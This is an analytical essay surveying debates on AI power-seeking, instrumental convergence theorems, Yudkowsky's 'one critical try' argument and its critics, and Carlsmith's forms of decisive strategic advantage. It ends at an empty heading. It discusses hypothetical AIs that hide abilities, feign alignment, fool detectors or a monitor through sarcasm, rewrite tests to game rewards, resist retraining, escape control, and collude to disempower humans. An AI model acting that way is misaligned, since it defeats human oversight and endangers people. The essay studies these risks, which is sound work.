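Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders often argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid each month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue similarly that a state that seeks power does not necessarily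 destroy every rival, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in rival states.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that something useful to have may not be worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow then grants Bostrom's side the large assumption that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Even then, in a one-off decision between any two actions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. For example, it is as likely to prefer gardening to wiping out humanity as the reverse.

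Gallow does find that random desires lead to three biases. Two of them somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance and, in a series of decisions, actions that keep more choices open. For example, an AI might play a game with ten prizes, in which it can take the prize on offer each day or wait for the next one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it has a nine in ten chance of letting the first one go. But a bias towards keeping choices open is not the same as a bias towards survival. If an AI gets another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette, while the safe option ends the game, this bias favours playing.

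The third bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if each is equally likely to be its favourite, it will keep them two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent doesn't fail to take the means to its goal merely by changing that goal. That seems right once the goal has changed, but an AI deciding whether to allow the change would still judge the results by its present goal.

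Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but will probably say neither.

### The power-seeking theorems

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known theorems are from 2021, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, and Thorstad examines them in detail. They define power as how well an agent can expect to do, averaged over the goals it might have:

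Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current situation, V*(s) is the most reward it can collect from there, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being there. E is the average over possible goals. γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite.

The theorems work by swapping rewards between situations and counting how often each choice is best. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of three places. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the shutdown state and the three places. The agent shuts down in the 6 where shutdown has the highest reward and enters the room in the other 18. On this count, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents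 would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's most interesting objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland contains twelve places to count sheep, then it has 12 of the 15 places where the agent could settle, so by the same reasoning the agent has an 80% chance of going there and harming nobody. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same, then we can learn little about what real agents want by counting states. The objection shows that the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the world, though it does not show that an AI would accept shutdown.

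### The reply from near-absolute power

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. Money, for example, may let an agent raise the probability of almost anything it wants. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there.

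Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally will choose the first option, while an agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both choices, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict agents' choices in every case.

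The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that such power would tempt most agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Instrumental convergence is therefore much more informative about an AI that could plausibly take over the world than about one AI among many that can hold each other back.

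This is a good reply to the charge that convergence predicts nothing, but it does little to answer Thorstad's bank robber example. Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes, not how they reach them. Gallow allows an AI to care about its own actions, so it might prefer calculating pi to fighting a war, whatever it could gain from the war. Tarsney answers that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power than to like it. But he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he leaves open that training could reliably make them dislike seeking power.

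Power also need not come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They are so polite that any one of them could get any topping by asking, which gives each of them absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

### Whether ignorance is consistent with confidence

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, in a passage Gallow quotes, that if someone builds a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, "the obvious thing that would happen" is that everyone on Earth dies. The case for this begins with the claim that an AI could want almost anything. A critic may fairly ask how someone who cannot say what an AI will want can be so sure it will kill everyone.

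The lottery reply is that someone can be sure of losing without knowing the winning number. It answers the charge of contradiction, because someone can likewise be unsure which goal an AI will have and still be sure of something that nearly all the possible goals share. That confidence depends on three assumptions about the range of goals.

One argument for this view is that only a tiny share of possible goals would be good for humanity. But goals, unlike lottery tickets, do not come in equal units, and not knowing which goal an AI will have gives us no reason to prefer one way of counting them over another. If we divide goals into "good for humans" and "bad for humans" and treat the two as equally likely, the chance of survival is 50%. If we instead give equal weight to every possible arrangement of the world's matter, it is close to zero.

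Another assumption is that each possible outcome of the draw is about equally likely. Suppose an AI is safe only if it acquires ten separate traits. If each trait is an independent coin toss, the chance of getting all ten is 1 in 1,024. If training instead gets each trait right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. The safe combination is one of 1,024 possible combinations in both cases, so estimating how likely it is also requires some knowledge of how training produces goals.

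The lottery reply also works only if nearly every goal that is not good for humanity is deadly, just as every lottery ticket that does not win loses. But Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to gather resources or improve itself, because that would delay the milk. It would not bring about a wonderful future, but it would not kill anyone either. The reply relies on instrumental convergence to explain why harmless-looking goals like calculating pi would be deadly, so the objections to convergence count against it too. A milder conclusion needs much less support, and Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

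Defenders of convergence sometimes argue that a superintelligence would seek resources and power because it could get them at little cost. Gallow finds this inconsistent too, because a cost is something an agent does not want, so calling the costs low is a claim about the AI's desires. This objection is partly right, but greater ability does lower some costs for almost any goal. An AI that could take over in an hour, with little risk of failure, would give up less of whatever else it wanted than one that needed ten years and a lot of luck. But greater ability does not lower the cost of harming people for an AI that minds doing so. Anyone confident of disaster must therefore believe that the AI will not mind enough to hold back, and ignorance of its goals cannot justify that belief.

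## The view that humanity gets only one chance

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers who cannot predict a superintelligence could not learn from its failures either, because the first serious failure would kill everyone. In his 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky thought that if people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the world, they would learn within a hundred years which ideas for alignment worked. Without such retries, he argued, people have to get the essential things right on the first critical try.

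### Before and after

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes this difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after", in a passage that Adler quotes in a review of the same name. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop developers from changing its goals. After the gap, it could kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers can safely test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work after it, under different conditions, when nobody can repair a failure. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that a space agency that crashes a lander on Mars can try again after spending a few years and some hundreds of millions of dollars.

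Failure here means a catastrophe. *Resources for Chapter 10*, a page on the book's website, defines the alignment of a superintelligence as getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe". A mistake such as booking someone on the wrong flight doesn't count as failure in this sense, because people can survive it and correct it.

Yudkowsky set out the argument again at length in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He compares testing a weak AI with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The test fails even if the borrower stays the same person and gets no smarter, because anyone can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing and a billion might be. In another comparison, the philosophers of a Greek city choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows that they are watching,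 and his mind will also change as he grows up. Similarly, an AI powerful enough to escape control would have an opportunity that the tested AI lacked, and probably a more capable mind.

The ten-dollar loan has some value as a test because it exposes anyone who would steal even ten dollars. Banks find people to trust with very large sums partly by increasing their responsibilities over many years and partly by making sure that no one person can move the money alone. But banks have also learned from large thefts that they survived, and nobody has similar experience with AI that could disempower humanity.

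*A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how an AI might try to take over with only a 10% chance of success, because it expects stronger AIs to arrive soon and thinks this is its best opportunity. Such an attempt would give people a warning. But a later AI with a 95% chance of success would be in a very different position, and its makers could not be sure that the fixes they had made to the earlier AI would still work.

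### Three historical failures

Yudkowsky uses three cases to argue that good preparation is often not enough when nobody can make repairs afterwards. The history below mostly follows his account.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Nobody could replace the battery, but the engineers had foreseen such problems and built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive another update to undo the damage, and NASA never regained contact.

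Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link made the lander easier to repair but did not bring it any closer. He compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without removing its weight, so the plane falls if they fail. AI developers have similar tools, since they can retrain a system or switch it off. But if a fault makes the system resist retraining, they can no longer rely on retraining to fix that fault.

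The Mars Observer case illustrates the limits of testing. NASA spent $813 million on this probe and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber or spin it in a centrifuge, but no test on Earth reproduced those eleven months. NASA's experience with earlier probes and its almost exact knowledge of the relevant physics brought the mission close to success but did not prevent the failure.

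Statistics could not have closed the gap between the tests and conditions in space. If engineers open and close a valve 1,000 times without a leak, they can be 95% confident that it leaks less than about 0.3% of the time, but only in conditions like those of the test. The figure does not apply to a valve that has spent eleven months in space. This is the same distribution shift that made the AI in CoinRun fail. Yudkowsky thinks that developers understand language models far less well than NASA understood valves, which is hard to dispute. He also thinks that the change from a harmless AI to one that could kill everyone is much bigger than the change from a test chamber to space. That is plausible, but he treats it as obvious, and there is no common scale for comparing the two changes.

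The Maginot Line case is about learning from experience. From 1929 France built a chain of forts that would have served it very well in the First World War. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army got through before the French could respond, and France fell. The French had learned from one war, but they discovered that the next was different only after they had lost. Yudkowsky compares their position with gambler's ruin, in which someone who stakes everything and loses has nothing left to bet with.

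Readers of the essay disputed this history. One, relying on military historians, commented that the forts were meant to push the Germans into attacking through Belgium, where the French field army would meet them in one decisive battle. The forts did this, but the field army lost. This correction does not affect the point that a defeated country gets no second try. But Yudkowsky himself mentions that French commanders ignored war games in which Germany came through the Ardennes. This weakens his point about experience, because the war games had revealed the fatal weakness before the war.

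Another reader claims that something similar happened before the Chernobyl explosion, which Yudkowsky also discusses. According to the comment, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which it later did, but the authorities thought the technical solution was too expensive. The comment gives no source. If it is right, people can sometimes find a fatal fault before it kills anyone, but the people in charge may not pay to fix it.

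A third reader would describe all three cases as failures of control, in which a system goes off course faster than anyone can correct it, rather than count tries. The Viking engineers lost their only means of correction. The Mars Observer team had no sensor to tell them that vapour was building up. The French misjudged both how fast the Germans would advance and how fast they themselves could respond. This description is more useful to developers than the word "one-shot", because they can measure how soon they would notice a fault in an AI and check whether they could still do anything about it by then.

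### What Yudkowsky does not claim

Yudkowsky claims that people will not learn enough about alignment before the first critical try. Some critics take him to mean that they can learn nothing, but he rejects this, and even in 2022 he wrote that people could "gather all sorts of information" from weaker systems. One commenter compares the critics to someone who, when a friend asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, replies that selling paintings brings in money. Another thinks the critics exaggerated only slightly, because the rest of the 2022 list is so negative about what experiments on weaker AI can teach. Several readers complained that the 2026 essay does little to establish how much such experiments can teach.

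The argument can hold even without a sudden takeoff. Mars Observer took eleven months to reach Mars, and the German army crossed the French border one battalion at a time, but in neither case did people have time to learn from the early stages and rebuild before the later ones. *Contra Collier on IABIED* also says that the book's central case does not depend on an AI that rapidly improves itself, although Yudkowsky thinks such an AI is fairly likely. Slower progress would still help if it gave people more time to learn, which is one reason critics expect many chances.

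Small steps help only if the early ones reveal something about the later ones. A commenter gives the example of someone who fears that a large nuclear bomb will set fire to the atmosphere. This person is not reassured that bombs a tenth or a fifth of the size did not. Smaller tests would be useful if physicists could measure something in them, such as how the heat escapes, and use it to calculate what the full-sized bomb would do. Anyone who hopes to approach superintelligence gradually needs to say what the equivalent measurement is.

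Yudkowsky also denies that he ever wanted developers to get everything right from pure theory, or that mathematics alone could prove an AI safe. One reader objected that he concedes too much. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure if certain assumptions hold, and then work hard to make sure they do. The reader thinks the builders of a superintelligence should do the same for at least the core of its code.

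Finally, he allows that people may find ways to survive a failure, such as catching a misaligned AI early and switching it off, or relying on several superintelligences to restrain one another. But he argues that any such scheme would itself have to work the first time. Adler makes the same point about early detection but is torn, because he feels that extra safeguards should be able to add some protection. He is right to hesitate, because if an AI has a 30% chance of being misaligned and a detector has a 90% chance of catching it, the risk falls to 3%, even though the detector also gets only one chance. This assumes, however, that whatever makes the AI dangerous does not also make the detector fail. A single error on Viking 1 both damaged the lander and removed the means of repairing it. Similarly, an AI clever enough to take over might also be clever enough to fool the detector.

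### Twenty faults

An invented example shows how much the number of tries matters. Its figures are not an estimate of anything about AI. Suppose that a design has 20 faults, that any one of them would be fatal after launch, and that the engineers have a 95% chance of catching each one beforehand, independently of the others. The chance that they catch them all is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

These are good engineers, who miss only one fault in twenty on average, but they will still fail nearly two times in three. Now suppose that they can survive a failed launch and search again, with the same 95% chance of catching each fault that is left. The chance that no fault remains after the second search is

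(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ ≈ 0.95

To do as well with a single search, they would have to catch each fault with a probability of 99.75%.

The chance of success on the first launch depends heavily on the assumptions. If only two of the 20 faults are fatal, it is about 90%. If all the faults have the same cause, so that the engineers find either all of them or none, it is 95%, but a second search might miss them for the same reason as the first. When there are many separate ways to fail and only one try, even a small error rate creates a large risk. Nobody knows how many separate ways superintelligence could fail, or how good developers would be at finding them.

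There may also be more than one critical try. One commenter expects a series of them, because each generation of AI will help to build the next, and any generation might be misaligned. The commenter guesses that humanity would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through a single critical try if the only other problem were people's usual over-optimism about their own projects. With two such tries, the chance of getting through both would be about 44%.

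### Whether one chance is a poor chance

Another commenter asked whether there is any extinction risk that humanity has more than one chance to deal with. Extinction is permanent whether an asteroid, climate change or an AI causes it. If "one chance" means only this, the phrase does not distinguish AI from other extinction risks.

The best of the replies is that people can often make several attempts to deal with a threat before it arrives. If astronomers spot an asteroid early enough, a space agency can send a mission to deflect it, see the mission fail and send another. The asteroid sets a time limit, but a failed mission does not bring it any closer. Building a superintelligence is different because the attempt creates the danger, and a failed attempt may stop people from ever making another. (It also differs in a more hopeful way, since people can put off building a superintelligence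 but cannot put off an asteroid.)

A try can also be only partly a first try, if it resembles what people have done before. The commenter who expects a series of critical tries gives the example of a capsule that takes astronauts to the International Space Station after ten identical capsules have arrived safely. The flight is critical for the astronauts, but it is hardly a first try. For AI, the commenter lists several differences that might matter, such as new training methods and new ideas that an AI encounters only after its release. The most unusual is that the AI may know when it is being tested. Engineers can test a spacecraft with a dummy that weighs as much as a person because the spacecraft cannot tell the two apart and behave better for the test. The commenter compares such an AI to spacecraft software with a setting that is 1 in every test and 0 whenever astronauts are aboard,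 and that affects the rest of the program in ways nobody can read.

People also often succeed at things they can try only once. One of the essay's readers pointed out that the German plan of 1940 also had one chance, and it worked. Even Viking 1 mostly succeeded, since it landed on Mars and ran for six years before the fatal update. Yudkowsky accepts that space probes succeed more often than not. The three failures were chosen to make a point, so they cannot show how often such projects fail.

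Cubesats are very small satellites that universities and companies build from standard parts. A former aerospace engineer says that until about 2009, around half of them never made contact after launch or stopped transmitting within days, and that the failure rate later fell to about 20%. The engineer thinks most of this improvement came from a few serious companies that launched many copies of the same satellite, and from beginners who bought parts that had already flown. So even beginners can succeed fairly often at an easy task, but much of the later progress came from repetition, which isn't possible when the first critical try has to succeed.

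Yudkowsky answers that good engineers succeed because they attempt only what they have strong reasons to think will work. If someone asked NASA's engineers for a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, they would refuse, because nobody knows what such a virus would look like. He puts aligned superintelligence in the same category, and thinks scientists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what happens inside a language model. This is a serious argument, but it is mainly about how little people know. Someone who thinks alignment is more like building a cubesat can agree that humanity gets one chance and still expect it to go well.

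Kraus doubts that comparisons with older technologies can settle how hard alignment is, since superintelligence has no clear precedent. Besides space probes, Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares alignment to nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than operators can respond, and to computer security, where an attacker looks for the rare cases that the defenders forgot. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some comparisons make alignment look easier, and respond by listing ways a superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, such as its ability to copy and improve itself. Kraus replies that this is just another analogy. One could equally say that nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while AI has mostly grown out of fairly harmless chat assistants. This is less reassuring now that companies are also turning the assistants into agents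 that act on their own.

The comparisons with reactors and rockets make the problem look too easy in one way. Adler notes that nuclear engineers know the exact rate of neutron multiplication at which a reaction runs out of control, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI. NASA also knows when it is launching a rocket, whereas a company might make the first critical try without realising it, by running a system it thinks is a modest improvement on the last one.

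The difficulty of succeeding at the first attempt may also apply to the AI. A commenter asked why the first AI that tries to take over the world would succeed if projects that nobody can rehearse usually fail. One reply was that an adult would beat a baby at chess even if they played only one game. Another was that the two sides face different consequences for failure. If an AI's first plan failed and nobody noticed, it could try another, and a failed plan that involved a deadly virus could still kill everyone.

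These replies hold for an AI that is far more capable than people. But the first AI to attempt a takeover might be only slightly more capable, and it would have no experimental data on how humanity reacts. If it failed and people noticed, they could learn from the failure. The same commenter fears that a few clumsy attempts might wrongly convince people that rogue AI is easy to stop, while later AIs could study what went wrong.

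## The view that there will be many chances to learn

Many AI safety researchers accept that there will be a first critical try but expect people to learn a great deal before then. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of often conflating the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano agrees with the first claim but thinks people will learn a lot from experiments on earlier systems. Yudkowsky denies believing the second claim, so they disagree about how much people can learn and whether it will be enough.

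The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2024 that a critical try, one where people could not learn from a failure, need not be frightening. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could be poisoned, but people drink it because they have good reason to think it is safe. Carlsmith thinks that when people succeed on the first attempt at something very difficult, such as landing on the moon, they have usually worked beforehand in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. Someone who expects the first critical try with AI to fail therefore has to show both that there is only one chance and that no safe conditions are close enough to the real ones.

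### What weaker systems can teach

Yudkowsky often describes an AI that designs tiny molecular machines and uses them to overpower everyone. Christiano thinks companies will first have slightly less impressive AIs, which will already have either killed people in a more ordinary way or transformed human research. An AI could upset this order by hiding its abilities until it was ready to attack. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to produce impressive results, so gradient descent would select against any that held back. This is a good reason to expect people to see an AI's abilities early, at least the ones that developers score. It is a weaker reason to expect them to see its intentions, since an AI could do its best work in chemistry and still conceal what it would do with more freedom.

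He also denies that alignment methods will have to survive a single large jump from low to high intelligence, because developers keep training a system as it becomes more capable and can correct its behaviour at each stage. This narrows the gap in intelligence between one test and the next, but it doesn't remove the problem Yudkowsky illustrated with the ten-dollar loan. A borrower may repay a long series of slightly larger loans and still keep the first one worth stealing, and an AI may likewise behave well at every stage until it has an opportunity to escape control.

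Yudkowsky argues in his 2022 list that people will not see many of the problems in advance, partly because an AI may pretend to be aligned. Christiano answers that researchers can study this pretence before it becomes dangerous. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them. If they don't, the pretence alone would be fatal, so the problems it hides hardly matter. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, adds in a similar 2022 list of disagreements that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, much as small children do, which would give people some chances to improve their methods.

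AI systems may also help with the research. Christiano expects them to suggest ideas, find flaws in them and propose fixes well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks, they could greatly speed up alignment work too. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, because if humans cannot align AI, it is not obvious that AIs can. Some optimists hope that people can align an AI only slightly smarter than themselves, whose work they can still check, and that this AI can then align a slightly smarter successor, and so on. People would have to align only the first system themselves, but every later system would depend on how well they did it.

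Marks restated his view in 2026, in the comments on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. He thinks there is some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially reduce that chance. This preparation includes research on weaker systems, making the world harder to attack, and getting as much useful work as possible out of AIs that are not yet dangerous. It will help more if there is plenty of time, people take it seriously, and the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. Marks expects only a limited number of rounds of preparation, ending either in catastrophe or with AIs that people can trust to handle the rest.

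One reader of the essay pointed out that the risk has to fall quickly from round to round. Suppose that the second generation of AI has a 1/2 chance of causing a catastrophe, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The chance of surviving every generation up to the Nth is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × … × (1 − 1/N) = 1/N

Each generation is safer than the last, but the chance of surviving the first hundred is only 1%. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of surviving any number of generations is at least 1/2. Another commenter expects most improvements in AI to come after humans have handed over the work, so trustworthy AIs would have to keep building trustworthy successors without human correction. Marks's view therefore depends heavily on the AIs at the end of the process being able to keep the risk very low permanently.

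Christiano worries most that people may not use their chances to learn. Engineers usually fix a fault because their product fails otherwise, but he thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He therefore doesn't expect practical necessity to force them to solve it in time, and he thinks there may be no alarm that convinces everyone. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder scientifically.

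Marks is more hopeful about commercial pressure. An electricity company will not let an AI run its power grid if the AI keeps doing unsafe things, so the developer has to fix the problem to make the sale. That seems right for faults that customers notice, but commercial pressure gives developers no reason to fix a fault that appears only when an AI could take over.

### Whether the argument needs an abrupt break

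In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier argues that their claim that people will have only one chance rests on an unstated assumption that existing AIs differ so much from superintelligence that studying them teaches people nothing. She thinks people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She notes that Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but people have had plenty of time to study systems in between.

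Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that having only one chance does not make preparation useless. If astronomers found a killer asteroid when there was time for only one mission, everything people knew about spacecraft would still be relevant. Harms thinks Yudkowsky regards present research as insufficient, not irrelevant. Harms accepts that working with weaker AIs might improve people's skills, as fighting weak enemies prepares a video game player for the final opponent. But he says this is practice on an easier goal, not a second attempt at the real one.

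Harms also says that continuous progress need not be slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that extends existing trends, arrives at AIs that improve themselves and kill everyone. A smooth rise in ability might still produce a new kind of behaviour. An AI too weak to take over has little reason to think about doing so, and the first one strong enough might also be the first to plan seriously for it. Harms says this may or may not happen, and that the uncertainty makes him more worried.

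In the comments on Harms's essay, Collier withdrew her suggestion that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on an AI improving itself explosively. She still thinks it depends on some radical break, because they claim that current methods will certainly fail, not just that they might. She also denies that an AI becomes able to take over the world at a fixed level of intelligence, since whether it can depends on the world as well as on the AI. She expects a wide range of AIs that are better than human experts but could not take over alone, and thinks the outcome in that range will depend on how people respond.

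Much of the exchange was about Sable, a fictional AI in the book that works out how to escape its makers' control when they leave it to think overnight. Collier saw this as a sudden break. One commenter replied that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the main difference is that Sable is clever enough to make a plan work. Collier answered that if Sable's behaviour is only a stronger version of what people have already seen, what they learned from earlier AIs ought to help them contain it. The book describes those lessons as shallow tricks that deep capabilities will eventually defeat. Collier objected that calling the tricks shallow assumes they will fail without explaining why.

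Another commenter described how even a small change in an AI might defeat a safeguard. In the example, a humourless overseer reads everything the AI thinks, and the AI starts to use sarcasm. The words look as harmless as before, but the overseer no longer understands them. The example shows that a safeguard can fail without the AI becoming much more intelligent. It doesn't show that every safeguard will fail, or that people would be too slow to notice and replace the overseer.

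The commenters also disagreed about what past failures show. Collier thinks that companies could have prevented most of the troubling behaviour of chatbots up to 2025 but had poor incentives or did not try hard enough. A commenter pointed to reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to earn a high score, for example by rewriting the tests for its code. Companies knew about this before they released some of their models but could not fix it in time. Collier replied that they could solve that problem too if they made it a priority. If she is right, the main danger is that people will waste their chances to learn, which is close to what Christiano fears.

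Harms eventually agreed that the book does not show that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone. He thinks it is easy to predict what a godlike AI with the wrong goals would do to people, but hard to predict how advanced alignment research will be when someone first builds one. So he and Collier disagree less than it first seemed. Harms is right that people can have only one chance even if progress is smooth, but this doesn't make failure certain, as Collier points out.

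### From today's techniques to any techniques

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the related criticism that the book shifts between two claims. Sometimes it claims that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes it drops the qualification about techniques, as the title does. Shlegeris has some sympathy for the qualified claim but thinks the unqualified one needs a separate argument. In 1900, any attempt to fly to the moon with the techniques of the day would have failed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no attempt would ever succeed.

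Yudkowsky and Soares could fill the gap by arguing that companies will build superintelligence in a world much like today's, either because they will do so very soon or because weaker AI will change little before then. Shlegeris thinks they do not want to argue this, since they take no firm position on when superintelligence will arrive. They must therefore believe that the world may change a great deal without improving humanity's prospects, but he finds almost no argument for this in the book.

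Shlegeris thinks that before anyone builds a superintelligence, researchers will probably have worked with AIs much more powerful than today's, and will be far more used to seeing them take unintended actions with bad results. He thinks this will give people many opportunities to reduce the risk. But he doesn't consider any of the reasons for hope conclusive. Many of them require every company with a dangerous model to carry out safety measures competently, and he thinks it's very unclear whether they all will.

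Some defenders of the book reply that its thesis was always limited to modern methods. This makes the thesis easier to defend but leaves the title unsupported. Harms also rejects this defence, because what matters is whether alignment methods will be good enough when someone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can argue that the problem is too hard for any likely amount of progress to solve, but then they need to say how much progress is likely and how much the problem requires.

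### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith asks whether a first critical try has to happen. He ties it to the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage, and describes four forms this advantage could take, some easier to avoid than others.

A single AI has the advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share its goals and history, so a million cooperating copies of one model would count as one AI. He thinks people may be able to prevent any single AI from gaining this advantage, and should try to. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences such as computer security. This would be difficult if one AI started far ahead of the others, or if it could copy and improve itself very quickly.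 If people succeeded, they would survive a single misaligned AI's attempt to take over and could learn from it.

It is harder to prevent a group of AIs from gaining the advantage by coordinating, because people may need some AIs to hold back others. A bank might need an AI to protect it from AI hackers, and an army might need AI weapons to face an enemy that already has them. The AIs in such a world might be able to take over together, though none could alone. Carlsmith suggests relying where possible on other defences, such as people, technology that people can verify, and AI tools that do not act as independent agents. People could also monitor or cut the channels AIs would use to coordinate. He thinks this might work on AIs somewhat smarter than humans but would be difficult with highly superintelligent ones. He expects some group of AIs to gain this kind of advantage eventually if development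 continues.

AIs could also disempower humanity without coordinating, if enough of them sought power within a short period. They are very unlikely to do so simultaneously by chance, but a war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one AI's visible attempt might encourage others to join in. Carlsmith considers this harder to avoid than an advantage that depends on coordination, because stopping the AIs from communicating would not be enough.

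The same thing could happen over a long period. Suppose one AI escapes onto computers in one country, and six months later an unrelated AI escapes in another. If people need three months to deal with an escape, they can finish with the first before the second begins, but they would have to deal with both at once if the escapes came a few days apart. The extra time makes the long-period form easier to avoid than the short-period one. But if people respond too slowly to prevent it, even failures spread over years could add up to a disaster.

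AIs may not gain any of these advantages at a clear moment. Carlsmith notes that each system may just have a better chance of success than the last. One of his readers objected that people might lose meaningful control before any AI had a decisive advantage. For example, companies that wait for human approval might lose business to companies that let AIs decide, until few still wait. People might then be unable to reverse the change, even though no AI had tried to take over.

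### Whether rival AIs would check one another

People already live with groups that could seize power if all their members tried, such as the soldiers of many countries. Carlsmith asks how much of people's confidence that such groups will not do so depends on their good values, and how much on other things, such as the difficulty of organising a coup. Some people hope that several superintelligences would be in a similar position, and that if one broke the law, the others would stop it because they would all benefit from an orderly world.

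Yudkowsky replies in his 2026 essay that superintelligences could bargain with one another at humanity's expense. He expects them to reach an agreement that is close to Pareto-efficient, meaning that none of them could do better without another doing worse. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's land and humans control 10%. If the AIs protect the humans, they each keep 45%. If they agree to divide the humans' land equally, they each get 50% without having to fight each other. Yudkowsky compares the hope that rivalry will protect people with an alchemist's belief that several poisons will neutralise one another.

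Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in their book, using an example of thousands of superhuman AIs that wait until an attack would succeed. The argument for catastrophe therefore does not require a single AI to outpace all the others, and in the book's online material they say it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate.

The bargaining argument is strong if none of the AIs cares about people. But an AI that valued human survival more than an extra 5% of the land would refuse the bargain, and the other AI would have to fight it or offer it something better. The AIs also need to trust each other to keep the agreement, and an AI that expects its partner to attack it next may prefer to keep humans as allies. Yudkowsky assumes that superintelligences would be clever enough to solve this trust problem, which is plausible for very advanced AIs but less so for the first AIs that people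 use to guard other AIs.

How much rival AIs help also depends on whether they become misaligned for the same reasons. Suppose three companies each have an AI with a 30% chance of being misaligned. If the causes are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned is 2.7%. If the whole risk comes from one flaw in a training method they all use, the chance is 30%, and adding rivals makes no difference. For companies that use similar methods and data, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

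### Twenty faults, with rehearsals

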